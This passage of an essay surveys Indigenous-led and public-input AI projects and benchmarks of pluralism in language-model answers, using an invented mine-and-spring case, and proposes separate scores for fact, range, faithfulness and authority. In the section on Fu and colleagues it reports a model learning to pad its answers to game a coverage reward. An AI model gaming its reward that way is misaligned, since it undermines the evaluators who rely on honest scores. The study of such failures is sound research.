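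The picture was deliberately provocative, which made rejection easy. The result is weaker evidence about an ordinary assistant that explains whose Country a place is on and credits Aboriginal authors. A person whose family lost contact with its people might want help finding out which organisation to call, and could accept that help without treating the assistant as an Elder. Recordings of a real Elder, used with permission, would differ from both the picture and the assistant because the listener would know who was speaking.

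Participants were wary of AI but did not reject all of it. Their use of it was high and their confidence was mixed, according to Bledsoe's (2026) briefing on the report. One participant said that cultural authority must always stay "with mob" (Aboriginal people and their communities). Another said, "My biggest concern is that we get left behind." The researchers recommend giving Indigenous people formal decision-making roles in AI governance and setting clear limits on the use of AI in care, according to APO's library entry for the report, *Relational futures*.

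The report also connects AI with land through data centres, a connection that studies of chatbots' answers cannot show. Bledsoe quotes its statement that data centres are "deeply entangled with Country". An assistant that warns the Traditional Owner about pumping near her spring runs on machines that need power and cooling, often with water from somewhere else. Zhao and colleagues also mention campaigns against data centres on Native land in the United States. A people could object to that use of land even if the assistant wrote well about it.

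### Abundant Intelligences

The Relational Futures participants doubted that AI could take part in relationships. A larger programme, Abundant Intelligences, explores what AI would be like if its designers started from relationships. *Abundant intelligences* (Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez, 2024) argues that the industry's main fault is its narrow idea of knowledge, which ethics rules alone will not correct.

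Lewis and his co-authors draw on Indigenous knowledge systems to argue that intelligence depends on the relationships an agent is already part of, including those with a particular place and its other beings. They contrast this with a much-cited definition by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which makes intelligence a property of an individual by defining it as an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The paper also identifies assumptions that engineers build into software, such as that the user is an individual who puts her own well-being first.

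An assistant that treats the Traditional Owner as an individual user might help her make up her own mind about the mine, while one built on relational assumptions might first ask which other families share responsibility for the spring and whether she wants help preparing for a meeting with them.

Lewis and colleagues also object that Legg and Hutter drew on a 1994 public statement about intelligence that made claims about racial differences in IQ. That origin doesn't show that the definition is wrong, and a researcher can measure how well an agent reaches its goals without accepting those claims. Their point about relationships is stronger because it doesn't depend on the definition's history. Legg and Hutter could reply that their definition already includes the environment, and that an agent that ignored the people around it would fail at many goals. But an agent could achieve those goals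 by treating relationships as useful means, whereas the relational account includes obligations that nobody chose.

The Canadian government is supporting the programme with a grant of more than $22 million, according to *Indigenous-Led AI*, an article from SSHRC, the country's social science research funder. The programme's website, Abundant Intelligences, lists 48 researchers and collaborators at universities and community organisations in Canada, the United States and New Zealand. They are organised into local groups called pods, each working with nearby Indigenous communities. One of the programme's four areas of interest is how traditional land management could inform AI systems for managing and restoring land. A system for planning grassland burns, for instance, would need information about the seasons and about who may light the fire.

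The programme runs from March 2023 to February 2029 and is due to concentrate on technical problems in its last two years, so it is early to expect finished systems. Its results so far are mainly papers, meetings and creative work. MUTEK's notice for an August 2026 talk, *Land-Based AI Ecologies, presented by the Indigenous Screen Office* (2026), mentions archives that use AI and a responsive artwork system called Digital Wampum. No one seems to have published a test of how a system from the programme answers questions about land.

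In July 2026 the programme and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, held a gathering that drew more than 230 people in person and over 600 online. One of its main themes was how AI affects people's relations with one another, their lands and future generations, according to Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026). The gathering also produced the most concrete land tool in any of these projects, although the tool originated in a separate Mila course for First Nations, Inuit and Métis participants.

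Mila's *Indigenous Pathfinders in AI* (2026) describes LandLens, a tool that a team of three built in the seven-week course. It combines public satellite images, environmental data and maps to help Indigenous nations assess proposed developments. Its main purpose is to show cumulative effects. For example, a study of one mine may find a small loss of water, while the satellite record shows that roads, wells and earlier mines have been drying the same valley for decades. LandLens would not show which family has duties there, and the nation could add that knowledge or keep it private. A jury chose LandLens as one of two winners, but the prize does not show that the prototype's measurements are accurate.

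The other teams also built control over data into their tools. One language tool, visRecall, sorts material into three tiers, from sacred knowledge that never circulates to items open to everyone. Another, DataSov AI, lets a community query its own records on a private network. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* reports that the tools presented were meant to run locally in the communities they serve.

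### Asking the general public

Other projects consult people with no particular tie to one place. An early example is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a written constitution and trained a model to follow it. They then compared this model with one trained on a constitution Anthropic had written.

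The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The models performed about equally well in language and maths, and the one with the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable, but it did not test what either model wrote about land.

Its method would also work poorly for questions about land. People who identify only as American Indian or Alaska Native make up about 1% of the US population, so a representative sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them to represent hundreds of nations. A statement also needed wide agreement to enter the constitution, which a small clan's view is unlikely to get, just as in a national survey.

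The Collective Intelligence Project now runs Global Dialogues, in which about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI and react to one another's answers. It publishes the results, and developers can choose whether to use them. A round in 2025 asked about people's relationships with animals and about AI that might interpret animal communication. People's opinions about animals don't establish who may speak for a particular place, such as a bay.

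Weval, from the same organisation, lets people write tests consisting of a question and a list of things a good answer should include or avoid. It puts the question to several models, and other models grade the answers. The Traditional Owners of a place could write a test that asks for a Welcome to Country. They could require the answer to explain who may give one, and mark it down for inventing a greeting in their language. Anyone could then repeat the test on each new model, which the small check by Australian researchers did not allow. The scores would mean little unless the models' grades matched those that the people who wrote the test would give.

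Microsoft Research, the Collective Intelligence Project and the Indian data company Karya worked together on Samiksha, a community benchmark for testing language models in India. Communities help decide which questions matter and what a good answer looks like in their own languages. The benchmark covers practical needs, including farming, so land appears mostly as a livelihood. A farmer's question about when to sow may also involve duties to a field or a grove, but a test will measure that only if someone includes it in the criteria for a good answer.

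### Who keeps the final say

A project's size is a poor guide to how much power its participants have. Global Dialogues reaches far more people than a school workshop, but its participants can only give their opinions. The table shows how much power each project gave its participants.

| Project | Level reached | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops by Zhao and colleagues | Shared design of ideas for tools | The researchers for the design, each teacher for the classroom |
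| Kumu study by Mhasakar and colleagues | Consultation | Whoever builds the tools |
| Relational Futures | Consultation, led by Indigenous researchers | Governments and companies |
| Abundant Intelligences | Shared design, with control as the aim | An Indigenous-led team and its partner communities |
| LandLens | Control of a prototype | The team, and any nation that chooses to use it |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Consultation that changed one model | Anthropic |
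| Global Dialogues | Consultation | Developers who read the results |
| Weval | Control of a test | The author for the test, developers for the models |
| Samiksha | Shared design of a test | The organisations that run it |

None of the projects gave a community control over a leading chatbot. Collective Constitutional AI came closest to changing one, but the company chose the method and could decide what to do with the result. Controlling a test gives a community some influence, because a poor public score can embarrass a developer, but less than a right to refuse would. A developer could still release a model that the Traditional Owners had failed for inventing a greeting.

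A project can also be led by Indigenous people without being controlled by a community. Carlson and Worrell are Indigenous researchers, but that does not give them authority over every participant's Country. The LandLens team made a tool for Indigenous nations in general, but each nation would still have to decide whether it wants its land in the system.

### Small samples and little power

A sample of 22 educators from one island is too small and too local to show how often ChatGPT offends Hawaiians. The educators volunteered to take part after school, so people who dislike AI may have stayed away. The 36 survey respondents in Australia are also too few to represent Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, who number close to a million. Zhao and colleagues accept that their specific findings may not hold elsewhere. They set out to identify concerns, so they did not count how often each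 one came up.

A small group can be enough for that purpose. One person who knows the history of the plantations can explain what is wrong with a pineapple puzzle, while a survey of 10,000 people who don't know it might miss the problem. But a small group can't support a general claim such as "Hawaiians want genealogies of sources". That idea came from a workshop of six people, and only a wider study could show how many others share it.

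The studies also share contributors. Three people helped write both Hawaiian papers, and Carlson is one of many contributors to *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique* (Barrowcliffe, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a meeting of over forty people in Sydney. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. But long relationships are one reason schools let the researchers in. The team that studied Hawaiian workshops included two people of Native Hawaiian descent and a local former teacher, although cultural outsiders ran the sessions and analysed the transcripts.

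For some questions, such as who may tell the story of a spring, participants should be judged by whether they have authority for the place and whether their own community recognises it, not by how representative they are. The workshops on Oʻahu did not try to establish whether participants had this authority. They recruited educators, some of them not Hawaiian, who could judge a lesson but had no mandate to speak for Hawaiians about land.

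The most serious objection to these audits is that participants lack power over developers. People can spend hours describing harm to a researcher, and the next model may still cause it. Zhao and colleagues reply that their participants rarely asked to change the platforms. They mostly wanted help with decisions they already controlled, such as whether a lesson suited their class, or whether to use AI for it at all. An audit can help with those decisions even if no company reads it.

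This reply works for a teacher who recognises the problem and is free to stop using the tool. It does less for a new teacher who hands out the pineapple puzzle without noticing the problem, or for a child using a chatbot at home. Local auditing also leaves the work to the people the model got wrong. The workshop participants received a $40 gift card for an hour, but a permanent database of reports would need experts in Hawaiian culture to review answers every year. The researchers warn against burdening marginalised people with that work, but they don't say in their design who would pay for it.

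## How pluralism on land questions could be measured

A people that wants to know whether assistants describe its river fairly needs a test that anyone can repeat on each new model. Researchers have built several tests of pluralism in the last two years. None of them is about land, but the designers of a land test could learn from a method or a mistake in each.

### Coverage and validity

Overton pluralism, where one answer sets out the range of reasonable views, is the easiest kind to turn into a number. Researchers collect a reference set of views from people, list the views in a model's answer, and count the matches. Wu and Bodhwani define two scores:

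coverage = matching views / views in the reference set

validity = matching views / views in the answer

Suppose that people around the invented lithium mine express five views. Some want the mine for its jobs, some would accept it with a limit on pumping, some want the gorge left as it is, and some think that batteries justify some local damage. The families responsible for the spring say that they have no right to trade away their duty to it. An assistant's answer gives six views. Four match the reference set. Nobody in the area expressed the other two, which are that the company should use seawater and that tourism could replace every job. The answer also omits the families' duty. Coverage is 4/5, or 0.80, and validity is 4/6, or 0.67.

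Coverage has to be measured alongside validity because a model can raise coverage just by writing more. An answer with 30 views might include all five valid ones by luck and get 1.0 for coverage, but its validity would be 5/30, or 0.17. Evaluators also have to remove duplicates, since "the mine brings wages" and "the mine brings paid work" are the same view.

The validity score is reliable only if the reference set is complete. Suppose a national survey had found only the views about the jobs, the limit on pumping and the empty gorge. An answer that gave all three and added the families' duty would score 3/3 for coverage but 3/4 for validity. Deleting the duty would raise its validity to 3/3, so training a model on this score would teach it to leave the families out. When a view in an answer has no match in the reference set, a person has to check whether the model made it up or the survey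 missed it.

### Counting people or counting views

Researchers also have to decide whether a view that more people hold should count for more. Here is a simpler case with four views.

| View of the mine | Share of residents | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Approve it for the jobs | 60% | Yes |
| Approve it with a limit on pumping | 25% | Yes |
| Keep the gorge unbuilt | 12% | Yes |
| A duty to the spring rules it out | 3% | No |

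Coverage weighted by population is 0.60 + 0.25 + 0.12 = 0.97, which looks nearly perfect. It is only 3/4, or 0.75, when each view counts equally. If the answer had instead left out the residents who want the jobs, the weighted score would have dropped to 0.40, while the unweighted score would still have been 0.75.

Neither method suits a small people with special authority over the land. Under the weighted score, an answer loses only three points out of 100 for omitting the only residents who can speak for the spring, and in a national survey the loss would be too small to notice. Counting by view makes the omission more visible but treats the duty as equal to a liking for empty gorges. The score also depends on how finely researchers divide the other views. If they split the case for jobs into ten versions, the duty would be one view of 13, and an answer that omitted it would still score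 12/13, or 0.92.

It makes more sense to score authority separately than to give the families' view a larger weight, such as half the total. Somebody would have to pick the weight, and weighting treats authority as an amount of opinion, which it isn't. The separate score would be pass or fail, depending on whether the answer states whose spring it is, and good coverage of everything else could not make up for leaving that out. Ordinary counting is fine for the question of how many miners want the work, because the families have no special standing on it.

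### OvertonBench

OvertonBench is the largest test of coverage with real people. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans and used 60 questions, 15 of them political and the rest about subjects such as family, religion and work. For each of three questions, participants wrote a short statement of their own view, then rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it. They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

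Software then grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer is at least 4. The best feature of this design is that the people who hold a view decide whether an answer represents it. Members of a clan could judge descriptions of their own duty in the same way.

On average, each model covered between 35% and 41% of the viewpoints, and the eight models' answers combined covered only 69%. Weighted by population, the average score was 0.48. A hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in a large group may disagree more about whether an answer represents them, which would make the threshold harder to reach.

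The question closest to land was about climate policy, and the voting on it revealed four groups with different viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each satisfied one group, so both scored 0.25 when the groups counted equally. When the groups were weighted by population, o4-mini scored 0.80 and Llama 0.05, because o4-mini had satisfied a much larger group. GPT-4.1 and two other models satisfied no group.

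Only about 60 people answered each question, so a viewpoint with a 5% share belonged to about three of them. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight viewpoints, but the groups it satisfied made up only 6.8% of the participants, or about four people, so each group was probably one person. A score that counts every view equally can therefore depend on very few ratings. The sample also matched the American population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party, so very few of each question's raters would have been Native American.

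*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that this kind of score always improves as an answer adds perspectives, even though adding one group's view may reduce another group's approval and long answers are harder to read. The formula does always reward added perspectives, but it is less clear that the experiment did, because people could give a lower rating to an answer that buried their view among others. The Traditional Owner might do that if an answer set her duty beside a list of wages. Her lower rating would be a good reason to look at the wording, but it wouldn't prove that the answer should have left out the wages.

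Collecting ratings from people is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them for the political questions, using each person's written statement and some of that person's ratings of other answers. The predicted ranking of the models agreed well with the human one, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.23 with human ratings to 0.33 with predicted ones, which moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

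### Can models tell views apart?

An automated test of coverage needs software that can recognise the same view in different words. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this in *PERSPECTRA*. They took 762 short arguments on 100 topics from Kialo, a debating website that sorts arguments into pros and cons. GPT-4o then expanded each argument into five versions of about 100 words, in the style of Reddit comments. The researchers gave 12 models and some people three kinds of task built from these texts.

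| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a passage | 36.2% correct | 44.0% correct |
| Match an expanded argument to the original | 85.4% correct | 90.6% correct |
| Say which side a mixed passage favours | 76.4% correct | 85.6% correct |

The models included GPT-4o and small open-weight ones, so newer models may well do better. A bigger problem is that people miscounted the views in a passage more than half the time, though usually by only one or so. The number of views is therefore partly a matter of judgement, which makes a coverage score uncertain too.

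Nie and colleagues found that in the 47 passages every model had miscounted, 71.5% of the wrong answers were too high. The models had counted rewordings of the same opinion as separate opinions. A judge that makes this error could find three views in an answer that makes the same argument for jobs in three ways.

Judges can also merge views that people want to keep separate. One passage said that trophy hunting pays for conservation and that the money also helps local communities. The correct match was "Trophy hunting helps conservation efforts", but models easily confused it with "Trophy hunting benefits local communities". In the spring example, "keep it flowing because we drink from it" and "keep it flowing because it is family" are both cons in a debate about the mine, so a judge that looks for positions could treat them as the same view. PERSPECTRA's format records which side people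 are on, but a test of pluralism on land questions would also have to record their reasons.

Models often misread concessions too. Every model chose the wrong side for 34 of the mixed passages, and 20 of those contained arguments that began with a concession to the other side. A model could count a Traditional Owner as supporting a mine if they first say that the town needs jobs and then refuse the mine.

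### Training a model to cover more views

Fu and colleagues used coverage to train models as well as to test them. Their model lists perspectives, then writes a readable summary. Software compares each listed perspective with each one in a reference set. Two perspectives match only if each is the other's closest counterpart and they are similar enough. The software then removes both from further matching, so no reference perspective counts twice. It also masks common words from the question, because otherwise two unlike views of a river could look similar just because both mention the river.

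Each answer then earns a reward with three parts:

reward = coverage (up to 1.5) + uniqueness (up to 0.3) + format (up to 0.2)

Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives divided by the number listed, so an answer that lists six but repeats one gets 5/6 before scaling. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

This worked well on questions like those in the training data. Qwen3-8B, a small model, went from 21.0 to 47.2 out of 100 on a measure of how well its answers matched the reference views. GPT-5.4, a far larger model told explicitly to give a range of perspectives, scored 39.2. But on a test less like the training data, an adapted version of OvertonBench with a model as judge, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead, at 0.441 against 0.428.

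Fu and colleagues also tried training without the reward for uniqueness, and the model's answers kept getting longer as it padded them to gain coverage. With the reward, the length stabilized. Wu and Bodhwani's validity score should detect this kind of padding, which the model here learned in training.

The reference views would be a serious weakness in a test of pluralism on land questions. A language model generated them, and people then reviewed them. Reviewers can remove a bad view but are less likely to notice a missing one. If the model that generated the views never connected springs with kinship, the trained model could mention that connection and get no credit. Fu and colleagues also had a model add views until every situation had at least five, whether or not people held that many.

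### Steering and proportions

Steerable pluralism, the ability to answer faithfully from within a stated framework, needs a different measure from coverage. People who share the Traditional Owner's responsibilities could list five points that a faithful answer to her should contain. Three might be the effect of pumping on the spring, the other families she should consult, and the records she can ask the company to disclose. The other two might be that compensation would not end her duty and that the duty also limits what her own relatives may do with the water.

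Suppose that the model makes one of the five points when the user states no view, and four after she describes her duty. It misses 80% of the list before and 20% after. Wu and Bodhwani measure steering by subtracting the second distance from the first:

improvement = distance from the target before − distance after = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

Their formula compares survey answers, but the same subtraction works for a checklist. Merely adding the word "Country" would leave the improvement at zero. They also say that the result should survive rewording of the user's statement, and that steering should not change answers when there is no reason for them to change. The forecast for the aquifer, for example, should stay the same.

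Measuring distributional pluralism requires many answers to the same question. Suppose again that 55% of the district's residents would approve the mine, 25% would approve it with a limit on pumping, and 20% would refuse it. Researchers ask two models the question 100 times each and compare the proportions of each model's answers with those of the residents. A common measure, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the proportions.

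| | Approve | Approve with a limit | Refuse | Distance from residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 55% | 25% | 20% | |
| Model A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Model B | 75% | 5% | 20% | 0.20 |

The two models get the same score, but Model A's answers leave out everyone who would refuse. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting missing answers separately from the overall distance. They also point out that the human figures are estimates. With a random sample of 100 residents, the margin of error on that 20% would be about eight points, and ten members of a clan would be too few to give a usable figure for that clan.

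Fixed options can also exclude some people's views. If the families at the spring think the district has no right to vote on the matter, none of the three answers represents their view. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a method that avoids this problem by comparing a model's free text directly with individual people's responses, without predefined categories.

### Matching the average and losing the variety

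A developer might try to improve a model's score for a culture by training the model on survey answers from that culture. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) show how this can go wrong. They had six small open-weight models answer 31 questions from the World Values Survey as particular people in 14 countries, described by traits such as country, age, sex and education. They then trained the models on real respondents' answers and asked the questions again.

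After training, every model came closer to the human answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but the answers also became much more alike. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity by how much a model's answers differed between people from different countries. Real people scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 after it, with one version of Gemma 2 falling to 0.5.

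That score compares countries with one another, so it doesn't directly measure disagreement inside a culture. The number of different answers to each question is a closer measure. Across the real respondents, a question drew 3.61 different answers on average, compared with between 2.1 and 2.7 for the untrained models and between 1.1 and 1.7 for the trained ones. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer to a question cannot show disagreement within any country.

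When asked about trusting people of another nationality, 53.8% of people said they trusted them somewhat, but nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues think the models settled on an option close to most of the human answers. Models can gain from doing this because the study's scoring rule gives partial credit for near misses. On a five-point scale, an answer one step away scores 0.75, an answer two steps away scores 0.5, and so on.

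An example with the mine shows why. Suppose that 40% of a clan strongly oppose the mine, 40% strongly support it and 20% are in the middle, and that a person's description gives no clue to their view. A model that always picks the middle scores 0.60 on average, while one that reproduces the clan's real proportions scores 0.52. The first model looks better aligned even though it represents a divided clan as indifferent.

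Zhang and colleagues used small models, a training sample of only 20 people per country, and only one kind of training, in which a model learns to copy example answers. Larger models, or training that rewards variety, might do better. But anyone who reports that a model matches a culture's average should also report how many of that culture's different answers the model still gives.

### Tests that accept only written records

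Factual accuracy scores are also biased, because people have to decide what counts as proof. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) examined SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that OpenAI published in 2024. Every question must have "a single, indisputable answer". The researchers found that encyclopedias were the main source for 72.8% of the questions, and community or social sources for less than 0.1%.

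Of the 128 questions about Colombia in SimpleQA, 117 ask when a municipality was founded, and Zahra and colleagues traced these to a single contributor. The answer is usually a date in a Spanish colonial record, which leaves out the history of people who may have lived there long before. Adding more countries to a test can therefore fail to broaden the kinds of knowledge it measures.

OpenAI could fairly reply that SimpleQA is meant to be narrow, and that questions with one checkable answer, such as a municipality's official founding date, are easy to mark. But people are wrong to treat a high score as evidence that a model has broad knowledge of a place.

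Zahra and colleagues overstate some of their claims. They write that every question requires English-language archives, but they gave every question the middle score on that point, which by their definition means alternatives exist, and some of the sources are Spanish Wikipedia pages. By their scoring, only 12.9% of the questions exclude oral or community knowledge. Two people who independently scored a sample also agreed poorly on several of the six criteria, including how questions treat the Global South. The figures about sources and Colombia are much more reliable than the overall scores for cultural bias.

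The archival rule would accept the year a surveyor first mapped the spring. It would probably exclude a family's account of how far the water fell in a drought 60 years ago, even if that account was better evidence about the mine. A land test could accept such evidence by recording who gave it and who confirmed it. Hydrologists could still compare it with their measurements, and if the two conflicted, a good answer would report both.

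### Model judges in five African communities

Most automated tests use one model to score another. In *Toward Cultural Alignment*, Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026) checked whether model judges agree with the communities described in the texts. They had models write 199 short illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes, set in five African communities. Nineteen people from those communities and five model judges then scored the stories from 0 to 100 for how well they fitted local life.

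| Community | Correlation between each judge and community scores |
|---|---|
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.39 to 0.51 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.26 to 0.40 |

A correlation of 1 would mean a judge's scores rose and fell exactly in step with the community's. The correlations were very good for the Luo, but no judge's correlation was statistically reliable for the AmaXhosa. A developer who checked the judges only on Luo stories would have trusted them too much elsewhere.

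A judge can also rank stories in roughly the right order and still score them all too high. The Xichangana representatives gave their stories 24.5 on average, and the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points higher. These representatives also agreed less with one another than members of the other groups did, partly because nearly all their scores were low. This lower agreement may explain some of the weak correlation, but it doesn't explain why the judges' scores were so much higher.

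The comments help explain what outsiders miss. One story described *umxhentso*, a traditional AmaXhosa dance, as a food. Other stories had no definite mistakes but so little local detail that an AmaXhosa participant said "anybody from any culture" could have told one of them. A model judge may give such a story a decent mark because nothing in it is wrong. A pleasant, accurate account of the spring could pass for the same reason, even if it left out the spring's people.

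The study had only three or four representatives per community and used stories about health, so it can't predict how judges would do on land. It does show that a judge needs to be checked against each people separately, and that Ochieng and colleagues were right to check the size of its scores as well as their order.

### Designing a test for land

The reference set should come from the people concerned. For the mine, the families responsible for the spring would write what a good answer should include about it, and miners and hikers would write their own views of the work and the gorge. Each entry should record who proposed it and who accepts it, including any disagreement within a family or a union, because otherwise a model could get credit for a stereotype. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found none that met their criteria for testing the range of views country by country or group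 by group, so such a test would be new. They propose putting the same question to several well-sampled groups and asking each group which views it finds relevant or defensible.

The prompts should include questions from someone who sees the land as kin, someone who sees it as a resource and someone who loves it as wilderness, along with versions that reveal no view. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with claims from real online discussions, and reports that the answers cover fewer of those claims when the user reveals a belief. This is a fault if the user asked for the range of views, but a narrower answer may be what she needs if she asked for help working out her own duty. The test therefore has to specify the task before anyone marks the answer.

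Each answer would then get up to four separate scores.

| Score | What the markers check | Who should mark it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Are the forecast, the law and the history right, and the same for every user? | Hydrologists, lawyers and people with long local knowledge |
| Range | Does the answer cover the views in the reference set without inventing others? | The people who hold each view |
| Faithfulness | Does it follow from the user's stated framework, including unwelcome points? | People who share that framework |
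| Authority | Does it say whose place this is and leave their decisions to them? | The people with authority for the place |

The markers should check each answer and also compare the facts given to different users. If the best forecast is that the aquifer will fall by two metres, an answer of one metre to the miner and three to the Traditional Owner would both be wrong, even though their average matches the forecast.

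The four scores should be published separately. A model that scored 0.95 for fact, 0.90 for range, 0.90 for faithfulness and 0.25 for authority would have a respectable-sounding average of 0.75, even though in three cases out of four it spoke for people it had no right to speak for.

A model should earn credit under authority when it rightly declines a request, such as one for a sacred story that only certain families may tell. A test that rewarded only declining would favour a model that refused every question about Indigenous people. The test therefore needs pairs of prompts (say, 20 pairs), with one prompt about restricted knowledge and one about something public, such as a treaty or a published book.

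| Model | Rightly declines (restricted) | Wrongly declines (public) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Answers everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Judges case by case | 17 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Only the third is any use. For full credit, the model should also say whom to ask and what is already public.

The answer key must never contain the restricted story. Markers don't need it, since any version is a wrong answer. The people who write the test could publish some of the prompts, for example through Weval, and keep the rest private so developers can't train models on them. They should also be able to change the test when their views change, or withdraw it.

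A small clan can't mark thousands of answers for every new model. A model judge could do the first round of marking after the clan has checked it on a sample, and people could mark all the answers about authority. This would still take work, and developers who use the results should pay for it.

### Can anyone score a duty?

The Traditional Owner could object to the whole design, as she could to an answer that only surveys people's views. When researchers list her duty, match it with a sentence and award a point, they treat it as one more opinion. Better weights wouldn't help, because the mistake is weighing a duty against preferences at all. A high score might even do harm if the mining company could advertise an assistant that scored 0.97 for respecting every point of view.

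Part of the reply is that a marker can check whether an answer describes the duty accurately without judging the duty itself, just as a teacher can mark an essay on Catholic doctrine without ruling on whether God exists. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between describing what people believe and deciding how to act on it. An answer that called the duty a "preference" or a "stakeholder concern" would lose marks for misdescribing it. A test that can catch this mistake is more useful to the families than no test, because models will go on describing their spring with or without one.

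Using separate scores addresses another part of the problem. The range score lists the duty beside other views because it measures what people in the district think. The authority score does not treat the duty as one view among several, so popular support for the mine cannot raise that score.

But the reply only partly answers the objection. The families would still have to put their Law into sentences that a stranger can grade, and some of it may be lost. A perfect score would show that the model had described the duty in words the families accept, but not that the model or the company using it had met any obligation to the spring.

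For those reasons, a people may decide not to take part, and the published results should then list its river as untested. Researchers shouldn't substitute a reference set from a national survey. A high score on that set would lead users to think the families had approved an answer they never saw, whereas a low score for omission would at least not mislead them.
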